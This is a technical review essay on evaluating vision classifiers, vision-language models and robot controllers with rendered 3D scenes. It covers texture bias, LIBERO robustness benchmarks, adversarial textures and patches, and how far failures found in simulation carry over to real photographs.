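In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) tested how the background affects shape bias. They removed the conflicting texture from everything outside the object and measured 86 models again. Shape bias rose substantially across the models, although the models and the objects' shapes were the same as before. The increase was about as large as the one from training on stylised images.

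3D tools avoid this problem by putting the texture only on the object. The model in 3DB still tended to follow the texture, so the background can't explain the whole effect.

Changing a texture doesn't by itself show which of its properties a model relies on. A leopard's skin has a distinctive colour and sharp-edged spots, and a model could respond to either. Removing a texture also puts another in its place. Perturber's untextured dog has a smooth, pale surface like glazed china, so the standard model could have classified it as "piggy bank" because of that texture.

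Reproducing a known effect is a useful check on a new tool. If Perturber had shown no response to texture, its users would have had reason to doubt the renderer or the controls. But two tests can also agree because they share a flaw. Both teams also built their tests around a published result, so it is hard to say whether someone who didn't know that result would have found the effect.

Perturber's controls allow a better test than replacing an animal's texture with another's. Users can gradually fade or blur the texture, and can repeat this on several objects. Comparing the resulting drop in performance with the drop from an equally visible but harmless change, such as a new colour, would help to distinguish reliance on texture from generally poor performance on unfamiliar objects.

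### Why one score can mislead

The shape-bias score also leaves out every answer that matches neither cue. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, point out that a model with 8% shape answers and 2% texture answers gets the same score as one with 80% and 20%, although the second model recognises ten times as much.

When Kim and colleagues let convolutional networks choose among all their labels, the networks' answers matched the shape in 4% of the cue-conflict images, the texture in 21%, and neither in three-quarters. With a restricted set of labels, 20% matched the shape and 30% the texture. Among the answers that matched either shape or texture, the proportion matching shape therefore rose from about 16% to 40% only because the scoring rule changed. People often disagreed about the textures too. Geirhos and colleagues had themselves noted that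 many of the images seemed hard to recognise.

Kim and colleagues propose scoring shape and texture separately, using new images that each show only one of these cues. Each score is the average of 1/r, where r is the position of the correct label in the model's ranking, so a correct label scores 1 in first place and 0.5 in second. A standard ResNet-50 has a texture preference of 49% by this method, compared with 77% on the original images.

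This new figure could shift with a different choice of classes. The shape images come from ten classes with distinctive shapes, such as hourglasses, and the texture images from ten with distinctive surfaces, such as strawberries. The team also validated its test partly by checking that each training method had the effect it expected, so the test can't independently confirm those expectations.

Doshi and colleagues measure how well models recognise overall shape without pairing it with a conflicting texture. They generate 16 square patches that can be arranged to form, for example, either a wolf or an elephant. A model scores only if it names both animals, which it can't do from the patches alone because both images use the same ones. A vision transformer trained on labelled images scored 24%, while a version of SigLIP, which learned from captioned images, scored 78%. Their ImageNet accuracies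 were almost the same, at 76% and 75%.

Adversarial training and training on stylised images both greatly raised shape bias but barely improved this score. Perturber's more robust models may therefore recognise an untextured dog because they have learned to give texture less weight, without having become much better at detecting how its parts fit together.

### Vision-language models

A vision-language model takes an image and a written question and answers in words. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2024) tested such models on the original cue-conflict images, asking them to pick one of the 16 categories. Their shape bias ranged from 52.9% to 73.8%, well above ResNet-50's 22% but below people's 96%. Changing only the wording of the prompt moved shape bias between 49% and 72%. The score depends on the prompt as well as the model, so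 an auditor who reports it should also report the prompt.

In *Shape and Texture Recognition in Large Vision-Language Models*, Eppel, Bismut and Strugatski (2025) showed each model one shape and asked which of three others was identical, so the models did not have to name any objects. Many of the shapes were irregular outlines taken from photographs. The results below are for Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model from 2024. People scored 100% throughout, and guessing would give 33%.

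| Shape | Background | Rotated? | Correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | Black | No | 100 |
| Black | Textured | No | 85 |
| Textured | Textured | No | 78 |
| Textured | Textured | Yes | 58 |

A textured background lowered the score by 15 points, and adding texture to the shape as well lowered it by another seven. Some of this drop may come from difficulty finding the outline rather than from a preference for texture. Eppel and colleagues ran a similar test on rendered 3D objects, changing their material, orientation and surroundings, and models again did worse than people.

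Silhouettes remove even more information. *BareBones* (Baranwal, Yadav and Rajora, 2026) tested 26 vision-language models on full-colour pictures and on silhouettes of the same objects. On 100 ImageNet classes, Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy fell from 84.6% to 17.1%. The size of the drop varied widely, although the researchers call the collapse universal. Claude Haiku 4.5 named 27.6% of Pokémon characters in colour and 27.4% in silhouette, and on a set of thin objects 16 open-weight models lost less than one percentage point on average.

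A silhouette lacks colour, background and internal outlines as well as texture, so this test can't show which missing cue caused a model's errors. Baranwal and colleagues also shrank the silhouettes to at most 200 pixels and acknowledge that low resolution may have caused some of the errors.

*Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that adding language to the training of image classifiers shifts them from texture towards shape on cue-conflict images. *SABRE* (2026) instead tests whether a model detects that a familiar object has an unexpected material. It edits only the object's surface, and people then check that the new material is recognisable and that the shape is undistorted. A similar check on 3D scenes would catch textures that nobody could identify.

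### Textures designed to cause errors

In a cue conflict, the researcher chooses a texture without consulting the model. An attacker can instead let the model's own output determine the texture. Hull, Wang and Chau (2023), in *Automated Simulations of Adversarial Attacks on Arbitrary Objects in Realistic Scenes*, present REVAMP, a program that does this with a differentiable renderer. The user picks a scene, an object and a wrong answer, such as "stop sign" for a mailbox. The program then looks for the texture T that minimises

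the average over camera positions c of loss(f(R(T, c)), wrong answer)

Here R renders the scene, f is the model under test, and the loss is low when the model gives the chosen wrong answer. After each render, the program calculates how each point of the texture affects the loss and adjusts the texture slightly to lower it. Using several camera positions makes the texture less likely to work from only one angle.

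The resulting pattern doesn't have to look like a stop sign to a person. It shows that some texture can cause the error, but reveals little about what the model uses to recognise mailboxes or stop signs in ordinary streets. A wrong answer on a leopard-skin mug is easier to interpret because people recognise the pattern, but it doesn't show how badly the worst texture could mislead the model.

An auditor concerned about deliberate attacks can usefully measure how much a texture must differ from the original before the model fails. More recent work, such as *Tex3D* (2026), optimises the textures of objects that robots must pick up and move.

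## Do scene changes expose failures in robot controllers and vision-language models?

Moving a camera or changing a robot arm's starting position can make a controller fail at tasks it normally completes. OpenVLA-OFT, a controller from 2025, succeeds in 97.1% of attempts on LIBERO, a widely used simulated test. Its success rate falls to 59.7% when the camera moves and to 37.2% when the arm starts in a different position. Newer controllers handle such changes better, but they still fail much more often than on the original tasks. Vision-language models also have trouble with controlled 3D scenes. They can tell that an object has turned, but they often can't tell how far.

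### How a model controls a robot

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the stove", and outputs movements for a robot. OpenVLA, an early open model of this kind, combines two image encoders with a language model of about 7 billion parameters. For each movement, it outputs seven numbers that set how the robot's hand moves and rotates and whether its gripper opens or closes. It picks each number from 256 possible values, much as a language model picks the next word.

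An image classifier's answer has no effect on the scene, but a robot's movement does. If R is the renderer and φ_t holds the scene parameters at step t, the model g chooses the movement

a_t = g(R(φ_t), instruction)

The simulator carries out a_t, which produces a new scene φ_{t+1}, and the cycle repeats until the robot finishes the task or runs out of time. Many newer models output several movements at once (eight for OpenVLA-OFT), and the robot carries out some or all of them before the model uses another image.

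### Why high scores on LIBERO left doubts

LIBERO, which Liu, Zhu and colleagues released in 2023, has 40 tabletop tasks in four suites. In the Spatial suite, the robot has to pick up a bowl from various places. The Object suite varies the groceries, the Goal suite varies the task for a few household objects, and the Long suite has tasks that combine several steps. *MachEmbodied-U0* (2026), which presents a recent controller, describes the standard test as 50 starting arrangements per task, or 2,000 attempts in all.

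These arrangements closely resemble the ones used in training. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), an extended version of the test, reports that high-scoring models made their usual grasping movement even after the target object had been replaced or removed. They moved almost the same way when the instruction was meaningless, and they reached for the target's usual position after the target had moved. A model could therefore score well by learning one movement for each familiar scene, although the paper notes that these examples don't prove memorisation.

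### What LIBERO-Plus changed

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, tested ten models while changing one of seven things:

- the camera, which they moved up to twice as far away, swung 15 to 75 degrees around the scene, or turned by 2 to 10 degrees
- the starting angles of the robot arm's joints
- the layout, by adding distracting objects or moving the target
- the lighting, including its colour, direction and shadows
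- the textures of the walls, floor and table
- the wording of the instruction
- the image quality, with effects such as blur and fog

The last two don't change the 3D scene. The table gives success rates for six of the models, and the bottom row gives the average loss for all ten.

| Model | No change (%) | Camera | Arm start | Layout | Lighting | Background | Wording | Image quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
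| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 31.6 | 4.4 | 25.3 | 26.8 | 19.3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 77.1 | 85.8 | 92.4 | 81.5 | 76.7 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 43.7 | 72.3 | 68.2 | 92.5 | 73.2 | 51.4 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 70.4 | 79.6 | 78.5 | 61.0 | 79.4 |
| π0-fast | 85.5 | 66.4 | 24.8 | 70.3 | 73.0 | 67.7 | 63.3 | 75.8 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 34.3 | 59.1 | 80.0 | 71.8 | 25.3 |
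| Average loss, all ten (points) | – | 62 | 60 | 30 | 30 | 23 | 25 | 40 |

Camera and arm changes reduced performance by far the most. Moving a camera 75 degrees around a table is a large change, although Fei and colleagues call the changes modest, and there is no common scale for comparing it with a change of light. The ranking therefore holds only for the ranges they chose.

The layout result combines the effects of adding objects to the table and moving the target. For five of the models, the extra objects lowered success only slightly, while moving the target lowered it a lot. These models could ignore distractions but seem to have learned where the target usually was.

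Rewording the instruction did surprisingly little harm, so Fei and colleagues removed it, and OpenVLA-OFT still did about as well on the Object suite. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, success dropped almost to zero. For example, when told to pick up the butter, the robot picked up the alphabet soup, as it had in the original task.

They conclude that models tend to ignore instructions completely, but their results for the separate suites don't fully support this. With reworded instructions, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 99.0% of Object tasks but only 53.2% of Goal tasks. Rewording would not affect a model that ignored instructions completely. OpenVLA-OFT probably uses the instruction when similar scenes come with different tasks, and ignores it when the scene alone is enough to identify the task.

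### When two things change at once

Fei and colleagues also tested OpenVLA-OFT with pairs of changes, using 2,000 attempts for each. To judge whether a pair does extra harm, we need to know what to expect if the two changes act independently. If each change removes a fixed share of the successes, the expected rate is

s_AB = s_A × s_B / s_0

where s_0 is the success rate without any change. In this experiment, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 57.3% of the time with a new camera position and 85.75% with a new background. Taking its LIBERO score of 97.1% as s_0, we would expect 50.6% with both. The actual rate was 37.7%.

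All 15 pairs fell 3 to 13 points short of the expected rate. Fei and colleagues used a different formula that gives zero under the same condition, and found a statistically significant shortfall for 12 of the pairs. The lowest rate, 19.05%, came from changing both the camera and the arm's starting position. A background that seems almost harmless when tested alone can thus cause many more failures when the camera has also moved.

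### Why the cause is harder to find

Success is easier to judge for a robot than for a classifier. The simulator checks whether the bowl is on the plate, whereas someone has to decide whether a classifier's answer, such as "piggy bank", is reasonable. *RoboSeed* (2026), which evaluates several controllers, found conflicting success labels for three of LIBERO-Plus's 10,030 tasks. One model scored 80.01% with all three counted as failures and 80.04% with all three counted as successes. A run labeled a success may still include problems, such as the robot knocking something over.

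Finding out what went wrong is harder because small errors can build up. A camera change may make the first movement slightly wrong, which puts the arm in an unfamiliar position and makes the next movement worse. If a task takes 300 movements and each has an independent 0.1% chance of an error that the robot can't recover from, the robot will finish the task 74% of the time. With a 1% chance per movement, it will finish only 5% of the time. Real errors aren't independent, and a robot can correct many of them, but the example shows how a small weakness in vision can greatly reduce the success rate.

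Looking at the scene more often did not consistently improve robots' success under disturbances. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* tested five models, varying how many planned movements the robot carried out before it used a new image. Average success under five kinds of disturbance was 21.6% when the robot carried out the whole plan, 24.1% with half of it and 19.2% with an eighth.

A second camera can also hide a weakness. Many robots have one on the wrist, where it moves with the arm and keeps nearly the same view of the gripper when the main camera moves. *Selective Cross-View Consistency for World Action Models* (2026) reports that a model with a wrist camera lost 19 points under LIBERO-Plus's camera changes, while a version with only the main camera lost 67. The wrist camera may also explain much of the resistance to lighting changes. When Fei and colleagues blacked out the main view, three models still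 succeeded in 43.6%, 43.0% and 67.3% of attempts. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) therefore hides the wrist view during training and testing.

An experiment in *LIBERO-Pro2.0* separates an obstacle's physical effect from its effect on the image. The simulator put an obstacle in the robot's path but left another route open. Cosmos Policy, a recent controller, succeeded in 9.0% of these attempts. It succeeded in 50.0% when the researchers briefly kept showing it the last image from before the obstacle appeared. Three of the other four models also did better with the outdated image. The obstacle was there in both cases, so many of the failures must have come from how the models reacted to the new image.

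### LIBERO-Pro2.0 and newer controllers

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* has 22 static perturbations, made before the robot starts, and 20 runtime perturbations, made while it is working. The static ones include swapping two objects, raising the surface where an object must go, and partly hiding the target. At runtime, the target may move as the robot reaches for it, or a camera may stop working. Some perturbations affect the robot's controls rather than the scene. People reviewed every altered task in six rounds to check that it was still possible.

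The tests used eight of LIBERO's tasks and 17 models. The bottom three models in this table are world-action models, which learn to predict future images as well as movements.

| Model | No change (%) | Static changes (%) | Runtime changes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 64.6 | 33.9 | 36.4 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 58.9 | 64.6 |
| π0.5 | 93.3 | 66.7 | 73.8 |
| MolmoAct2 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 76.9 |
| Cosmos Policy | 97.5 | 70.8 | 72.2 |
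| FastWAM | 97.8 | 55.9 | 70.1 |
| LingBot-VA | 98.5 | 68.7 | 81.8 |

On average, most of the newer models do better than OpenVLA-OFT, but FastWAM, from 2026, does slightly worse on static changes despite its higher ordinary score. Some individual results are extreme. With a fixed delay or similar timing change, 15 of the 17 models had a success rate of 5% or less, while LingBot-VA succeeded 86.7% of the time.

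*LIBERO-Pro2.0*'s results for combined changes are less trustworthy than those in LIBERO-Plus. It reports that five models "all collapse" when a change to an opening's size and position is combined with a new object colour. The models scored at least 69.6% with either change alone, but only 9.2–12.9% with both. A model that always completed one of the eight tasks and always failed the other seven would score 12.5%. All five models scored close to this despite being very different, so the combination may have made most of the tasks impossible.

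Another combination gave the opposite result. When an object blocked the place where the robot had to put something down, π0.5 succeeded in 19.8% of attempts. When the simulator also knocked the arm out of position, its success rate rose to 73.8%, and the other four models also improved. An extra disturbance should not make a task this much easier, so the two versions of the task probably differed in some other way.

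Newer models also score higher on LIBERO-Plus, where the best of the original ten scored 69.6% overall. *MachEmbodied-U0* reports 82.5% for its controller without training on the altered tasks. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8%, but only 60.9% when the camera moves. Some models also still struggle when the arm's starting position changes. The controller in *NF-VLA* (2026) succeeded in 96.9% of attempts with altered lighting but 53.8% with a different starting position.

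Natural changes aren't the only danger, since *Tex3D* reports that specially designed object textures alone made robots fail up to 96.7% of the time.

### Vision-language models in controlled scenes

General vision-language models are beginning to control robots too. *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026) trained one that succeeds in 74.4% of LIBERO attempts when it reasons at length, but in 21.9% when it reasons briefly. Most tests of these models still consist of questions about pictures, which makes it easier to isolate one skill.

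In *Rotated, but How Far?*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models, the newest of which was GPT-5.4, using photographs of 73 products on a turntable, taken every 5 degrees. They showed the models different views of the same product and asked about the rotation.

| Question | GPT-5.4 (%) | People (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Has the object turned? | 97.9 | 100.0 |
| Was the turn small, medium or large? | 53.1 | 88.9 |
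| Was it less than, equal to or more than 90°? | 40.3 | 93.3 |
| What was the exact angle? (multiple choice) | 34.6 | 56.5 |
| Which picture shows the object after a given turn? | 37.5 | 87.2 |

Guessing would be right 33.3% of the time on the second and third questions. People also found exact angles difficult but usually chose a nearby one, such as 45° for 30°. Three open-weight models instead answered 0°, 90° or 180° at least 91.8% of the time, and did the same without the pictures.

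A simple classifier trained on these models' internal activations judged small, medium and large rotations better than the models did. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models fail partly because they don't use the information about rotation that they have encoded.

*Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) tested 16 models, including GPT-5, Grok-4.20 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on computer-generated objects made of 10 to 15 coloured blocks, each shown from two opposite sides. When asked how many blocks of each colour an object had, people gave a completely correct answer 93.3% of the time and the best model did so 7.2% of the time.

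The researchers then showed one model, Qwen3.5-27B, the same blocks laid out as flat tiles, and its score rose from 3.0% to 52.4%. Many of the remaining errors came from confusing gold with yellow. When either answer counted as correct for both colours, the model scored 89.8% on the tiles but only 6.0% on the 3D objects, so counting coloured blocks was not the main difficulty. The test can't show whether the other errors on the 3D objects came from hidden blocks, the need to combine two views or the arrangement of the blocks.

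A third test varies layout. Distant objects usually appear higher in photographs, so a model can often judge distance from height alone. In *Why Far Looks Up*, Min, Jung and colleagues (2026) rendered a tunnel in which objects can sit on the floor, walls or ceiling. They kept two objects at fixed distances, moved each through 16 positions around the tunnel, and asked models which was closer. The score is the average probability a model gives the correct answer.

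Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored 0.776 when the farther object was higher and 0.360 when it was lower, so it often relied on height. The much larger Qwen3-VL-235B scored 0.948 and 0.880. On one set of photographs, the larger model's accuracy fell from 73.3% to 41.7% when the farther object was lower, but on another set it fell only from 98.1% to 90.8%. Height alone probably doesn't explain the larger drop, because photographs in which the farther object is lower may also be harder in other ways. The tunnel scene avoids this problem but is much simpler than a photograph.

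*E3VS-Bench* (2026) requires models to move through a reconstructed 3D scene to find a view that answers a question. Gemini 3.0 Flash did much better than the other models, while GPT-5.1 scored only slightly better than moving at random. However, the benchmark excludes questions that GPT-5.1 could answer from the starting view but didn't apply this filter to the other models, so the comparison is unfair to GPT-5.1.

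### What a published suite can still discover

LIBERO-Plus became a static benchmark once Fei and colleagues fixed its 10,030 tasks. *AgenticRoboRL* (2026), for example, follows an official protocol of one attempt per task and compares its results with a public leaderboard. Researchers can use such a benchmark to confirm that a new model has a known weakness and measure how large it is. The seven kinds of change in LIBERO-Plus came from a review of earlier tests, so even the first results mostly measured weaknesses that researchers already had reason to suspect.

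Developers can also train for a published suite. Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful runs with changes similar to the suite's, including camera angles only 5 degrees from those in the test. Success under camera changes rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, and the overall score rose from 67.9% to 79.5%. The training did not help on *LIBERO-Pro2.0*'s static changes, where the retrained model scored 59.2% and the version without this training scored 59.3%.

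A suite can't reveal a weakness along a new dimension until someone extends it. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* adds events that happen while the robot is moving. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026) defines 22 perturbations, including misleading extra instructions and camera shake, at three levels of severity. *LIBERO-RIG* (2026) varies the robot's physical setup, such as the table height and the position of the robot's base.

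## Is a failure in a rendered scene a real failure?

Most failures that occur in a careful render also occur in a photograph of the same scene. When Leclerc and colleagues rebuilt some of 3DB's scenes in a real room, about 85% of the time the classifier was right on both the render and the photograph or wrong on both. But a renderer with this level of agreement could still miss most real failures. And some failures carry over to photographs but don't matter, because a person couldn't name the object either or because no camera will ever capture such a scene.

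### Rebuilding 3DB's scenes in a real room

Physical transfer is the extent to which a failure found in a rendered scene also occurs in a photograph of the matching real scene. To measure it, Leclerc and colleagues made a detailed 3D copy of a studio room, including its lighting, and collected eight objects with matching 3D models. They used 3DB to render the objects in the virtual room in realistic positions and orientations, then classified the images with a ResNet-18.

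For each object, the team picked five scenes the model had got wrong and five it had got right, 80 in total. They put the real object roughly in place, then lined it up using a phone app that laid a see-through copy of the render over the camera's view. They then photographed the scene and ran the same model on the photograph.

The results agreed in about 68 of the 80 scenes, or 85%. Even if all 12 disagreements were among the 40 rendered failures, 70% of those failures would still have carried over. But with so few scenes, chance could shift the 85% agreement rate by about eight points either way.

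Agreement was higher for the bowl, the mug and the sandal than for metallic objects such as the hammer and the drill. This is probably because a 3D scan records reflections as part of the object's colour. A bright spot on the hammer's head then stays in place when the virtual hammer turns, but it would move on a real hammer. The team adjusted the surfaces' shininess and roughness by hand, and suspects that more precise adjustment would increase agreement further. Each object had only ten scenes, so one different result would change its agreement rate by ten percentage points.

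In a simple pose on a white background, the ResNet-18 recognised the rendered bowl only 17.5% of the time, compared with 84% for ImageNet's photographs of bowls. The model probably has trouble with this particular bowl in reality too, because its results on the renders predicted its results on photographs of the real bowl relatively well. Without the physical test, a tester might reasonably have blamed the renderer for the gap.

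A perfect renderer might not reach 100% agreement either. Madan and colleagues found that a tiny camera movement is often enough to change a classifier's answer, so a slightly misplaced object could do the same. To measure this effect, a tester could photograph a scene, take the object away, put it back and photograph it again. If the classifier gave the same answer for both photographs only 90% of the time, 85% would be close to the best possible result. Leclerc and colleagues don't report such a comparison.

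Their test also covered only a small part of what 3DB can change. It varied the position and orientation of objects in a single room that the team had modelled for the test. It didn't include the orange that the model got wrong against a mountain background or the mugs with animal skins. When the team filled a virtual mug with different mixtures of coffee, milk and water, the model gave the same label for every mixture from only 20.7% of viewpoints. That result is also untested, though it would be easy to check with a real mug.

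### How many real failures would a simulation miss?

Suppose a tester renders 1,000 scenes and the model fails on 50 of them. Suppose also that each result, failure or success, has an 85% chance of being the same in reality.

| Result in simulation | Scenes | Fail in reality | Succeed in reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 50 | about 42 | about 8 |
| Success | 950 | about 142 | about 808 |

Most of the 50 failures in simulation are real. But about 184 of the 1,000 scenes fail in reality, and only 23% of those failed in simulation. The rest are among the 950 scenes that seemed fine, because 15% of 950 is many more scenes than 85% of 50.

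This outcome depends mainly on how reliable the successes are. If 97% of them were also successes in reality, instead of 85%, only about 28 failures would go unnoticed and the simulation would have found 60% of all real failures. We can't tell from the 85% figure in 3DB's test which case is closer to the truth, because it averages equal numbers of failures and successes. It would be the same if 75% of the failures and 95% of the successes had the same result in reality. To estimate how many failures a simulation misses, a tester therefore has to rebuild and photograph some of the scenes that the model got right, which is easy to neglect when the aim is to find failures.

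### Comparing renders with photographs from the internet

Alcorn and colleagues checked their renders by screening the 3D models, not by building physical scenes. They bought about 100 models and kept 30 that looked real to people and that Inception-v3 recognised with high confidence. This makes it less likely that badly made models caused the failures on objects in unusual poses.

For 17 other objects, such as a 2014 Mercedes coupé, they found photographs of the exact real product and made 56 photograph-render pairs in the same way as for the main objects. Inception-v3's top label was the same for both pictures in 71.43% of the pairs. This test is stricter than the one for 3DB because the labels must match exactly. Two pictures of the same car count as a mismatch if the model labels one a sports car and the other a convertible.

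The team also collected 150 photographs that Inception-v3 had misclassified, five for each of the 30 main objects, and made matching renders. When the photograph looked unlike typical ImageNet pictures, Inception-v3 misclassified 98.3% of the renders too. This is weak evidence that the renders are realistic, though Alcorn and colleagues take it as confirmation. Inception-v3 misclassified about 97% of random poses in their main experiment, so it would probably have misclassified a render in an unusual pose whether or not the render closely resembled the photograph.

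The photographs that did look like typical ImageNet pictures are more informative. The model misclassified all of them, but it classified about 45% of the matching renders correctly. Alcorn and colleagues conclude that their 3D objects are easier to recognise than the real ones, as we would expect, since they had screened for objects that the model recognises well. A simulation using these objects would have missed nearly half of these real failures.

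Finally, the team filmed a phone, a pair of jeans, a street sign and an umbrella. Inception-v3 recognised all four in ordinary poses and misclassified them in unusual ones. The videos show that such failures occur with real objects, but they don't measure how often.

A tester can also use existing photographs to check a pattern found in renders. In 3DB's renders, the ResNet-18 seemed to do worse on a mug when the side opposite the handle was visible. Leclerc and colleagues looked through ImageNet's test photographs of mugs and found that the model did have trouble when the handle was hidden. This check takes very little work, but it only works for scenes that people have already photographed.

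### Rendering a real place

A different approach is to build the virtual scene from photographs of a real one. In *AdvScene*, Yuan and Zhang (2026) do this to study adversarial patches, printed patterns that an attacker sticks on an object to make a model misclassify it. They photograph a scene from many sides and use 3D Gaussian splatting to turn the pictures into a cloud of small, coloured, partly transparent blobs. A program then adds the patch to the cloud and renders the scene from new camera positions.

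To check the renders, Yuan and Zhang printed the patches and attached them to seven real objects, including a stop sign, a laptop and a book. They took about 300 photographs of each object, estimated the camera's position in each photograph, and rendered the virtual scene from the same position. They also tried a simpler method that warps a flat picture of the patch to match the camera angle and pastes it onto the image. The table shows how often the patch fooled a vision transformer.

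| Distance | Viewing angle | Photographs (%) | AdvScene (%) | Pasted patch (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | Under 15° | 62.6 | 58.6 | 50.0 |
| Under 1 m | 15–45° | 30.2 | 31.7 | 57.7 |
| Under 1 m | Over 45° | 0.2 | 0.0 | 59.9 |
| 1–3 m | Under 15° | 60.7 | 63.7 | 44.5 |
| 1–3 m | 15–45° | 49.0 | 53.4 | 47.2 |
| 1–3 m | Over 45° | 66.9 | 61.6 | 55.6 |
| Over 3 m | Under 15° | 24.7 | 42.2 | 13.9 |
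| Over 3 m | 15–45° | 20.2 | 34.8 | 8.3 |
| All | All | 45.3 | 46.0 | 51.7 |

Yuan and Zhang report 99.30% consistency between renders and photographs, using the formula

consistency = 1 − |success rate in renders − success rate in photographs|

This compares two averages, so it doesn't show whether the patch worked on both the photograph and the render in each pair. Suppose that in 100 pairs, the patch works in photographs 1 to 45 and renders 46 to 91. The success rates are 45% and 46%, so consistency is 99%, but the photograph and render agree in only nine pairs, where the patch fails in both. The consistency figure therefore can't be compared with 3DB's 85%, which comes from matching individual scenes.

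Errors in different rows can also cancel out. The pasted patch has an overall consistency of 93.54%, although it is wrong by about 60 points for close views from a steep angle. AdvScene's main advantage is that it gets those views right. But at distances over 3 metres, AdvScene overestimates the patch's success by 15 to 17 points, and the simpler method is closer to the photographs. Yuan and Zhang think small errors in the reconstruction or camera position matter more at that distance because the object covers few pixels. They based their later conclusions mainly on near and medium distances.

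AdvScene shows the value of breaking agreement down by scene type, since a tester can then ignore renders known to be unreliable. But the method can only test places that someone has already photographed thoroughly, and the experiments didn't vary the weather, shadows or light.

### Trying a second renderer

A failure that depends on how one renderer draws light or surfaces may disappear in another. Alcorn and colleagues used two renderers that lit objects differently even with the same settings, so they adjusted one by hand until the pictures looked similar. Scene parameters alone may therefore not be enough to reproduce a failure elsewhere.

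3DB normally uses the renderer Blender, but users can replace it, so a tester could render the same failing scenes with two programs and doubt any failure that occurs in only one. A failure that occurs in both is more credible but could still be false, because both programs would use the same 3D model. For example, a hammer with a reflection painted onto it would look wrong in either program.

### Can people recognise the poses that fool models?

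If nobody can tell what an object is from a given angle, we can't call a model's wrong answer a robustness failure, even if the render is perfectly realistic. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people are better at this than models.

They rendered 3D models from 51 ImageNet classes without a background, each at 180 random angles. They then used EfficientNet, a strong classifier, to choose the test images. For each object, they took an upright view, an unusual view that EfficientNet classified correctly and, where there was one, an unusual view that it misclassified. This gave 147 images.

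People and models chose between two labels for each image, the correct one and a wrong one taken from EfficientNet's guesses. Twelve people saw each image for 40 milliseconds and another twelve for 150 milliseconds. In both groups, a flickering pattern followed each image to interrupt further visual processing. All 24 people then saw the images again without a time limit.

| Observer | Upright (%) | Unusual poses (%) |
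|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0 | 98.9 |
| People, 150 ms | 98.0 | 88.4 |
| People, 40 ms | 90.2 | 69.8 |
| Five image classifiers (average) | 99.6 | 67.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1 | 62.5 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 84.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 97.7 |

With enough time, people recognised the objects in almost all the images, including the poses that had fooled EfficientNet, so the models' errors on those images were real failures. The synthetic look of the images can't explain the errors, because the five classifiers scored between 91.1% and 100% on renders turned by only 10 degrees.

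On the half of the unusual poses that EfficientNet had got right, people were almost perfect, while the best of the five classifiers scored only 82%. The other half were chosen because EfficientNet had failed on them, so including them could have made the comparison unfair to other networks.

Choosing between two labels was easier for people than naming the object would have been. Someone who did not recognize a tangle of metal legs could still work out the answer from the choices "stretcher" and "matchstick". Ollikka and colleagues acknowledge this, and point out that vision-language models could also use the choices this way but ordinary classifiers could not. People would therefore probably score below 98.9% if they had to name each object unaided.

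With no time limit, people took two seconds on average. When they saw an image for only 40 milliseconds, they did about as badly as the classifiers. If people checked a test at a glance, many fair images would therefore seem impossible to recognize.

People who saw an image for 40 milliseconds also made different mistakes from the classifiers. The classifiers tended to fail on the same images as each other, often where a detail was misleading but the overall structure was clear. People had trouble when the structure was ambiguous, such as with a jellyfish that could have been a lampshade, while the classifiers could use the fine pattern on the jellyfish's surface. An image that is hard for a person at a glance may therefore be a reasonable test for a model.

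### Newer comparisons with people

Gemini 1.5 Flash had almost matched people on these poses by 2024, so not all models find unusual poses difficult. But recognising one object is easier than working out how a scene looks from another viewpoint. *4MT-VLM* (September 2026) tested the second skill with viewpoint changes of at least 45 degrees. GPT-5.6 Luna identified 100% of the scenes when the viewpoint stayed the same but only 31% when it changed, where guessing would give 25%. It did reach 75% in one version of the test. None of the 14 open-weight models scored above 31%. GPT-5.6 Luna's perfect score without a viewpoint change shows that it understood the task and could make out the pictures.

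Training on several views of the same scene seems to help models perceive 3D shape. *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* (2026) compared models with more than 300 people at picking the object whose 3D shape didn't match the others. After adjustment for guessing, people scored 78.9% and VGGT, a model trained on multiple views, scored 83.0%. The difference was not statistically significant. DINOv2-Large, which VGGT uses to process each image, scored 28.5% by itself.

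People are no longer clearly better than the best model on this task, which makes it harder to use them to judge whether a test image is fair. If a model can identify an object that a person can't, the image must contain enough information to identify it. A person's failure therefore doesn't prove that the image is unfair, although a correct answer can show that it is fair.

### Views and shapes without a clear answer

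Some viewpoints hide the features that identify an object. Many of the images that people found hardest when shown for 40 milliseconds had a long object, such as a violin or a corkscrew, seen end-on. Others hid a distinctive part, such as the face of a watch. With more time, people can still identify the object in most of these poses.

Other views stay ambiguous however long someone looks. *Active Perception for Ambiguous Objects Classification* (2021) describes pairs of objects that differ on only one side, so a picture of any other side fits both equally well. The paper proposes an ambiguity score and uses it to leave such views out of the training data. A tester could filter test scenes in a similar way. One simple method is to render every object from many angles and find, for each view, the most similar view of an object from another class. If a barrel and a bowl look almost the same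 from below, as Shu and colleagues' results suggest, the tester would exclude both views.

When a robot's view is ambiguous, the correct response may be to move the camera and see another side. A test that requires a label from a single picture can't count that as correct.

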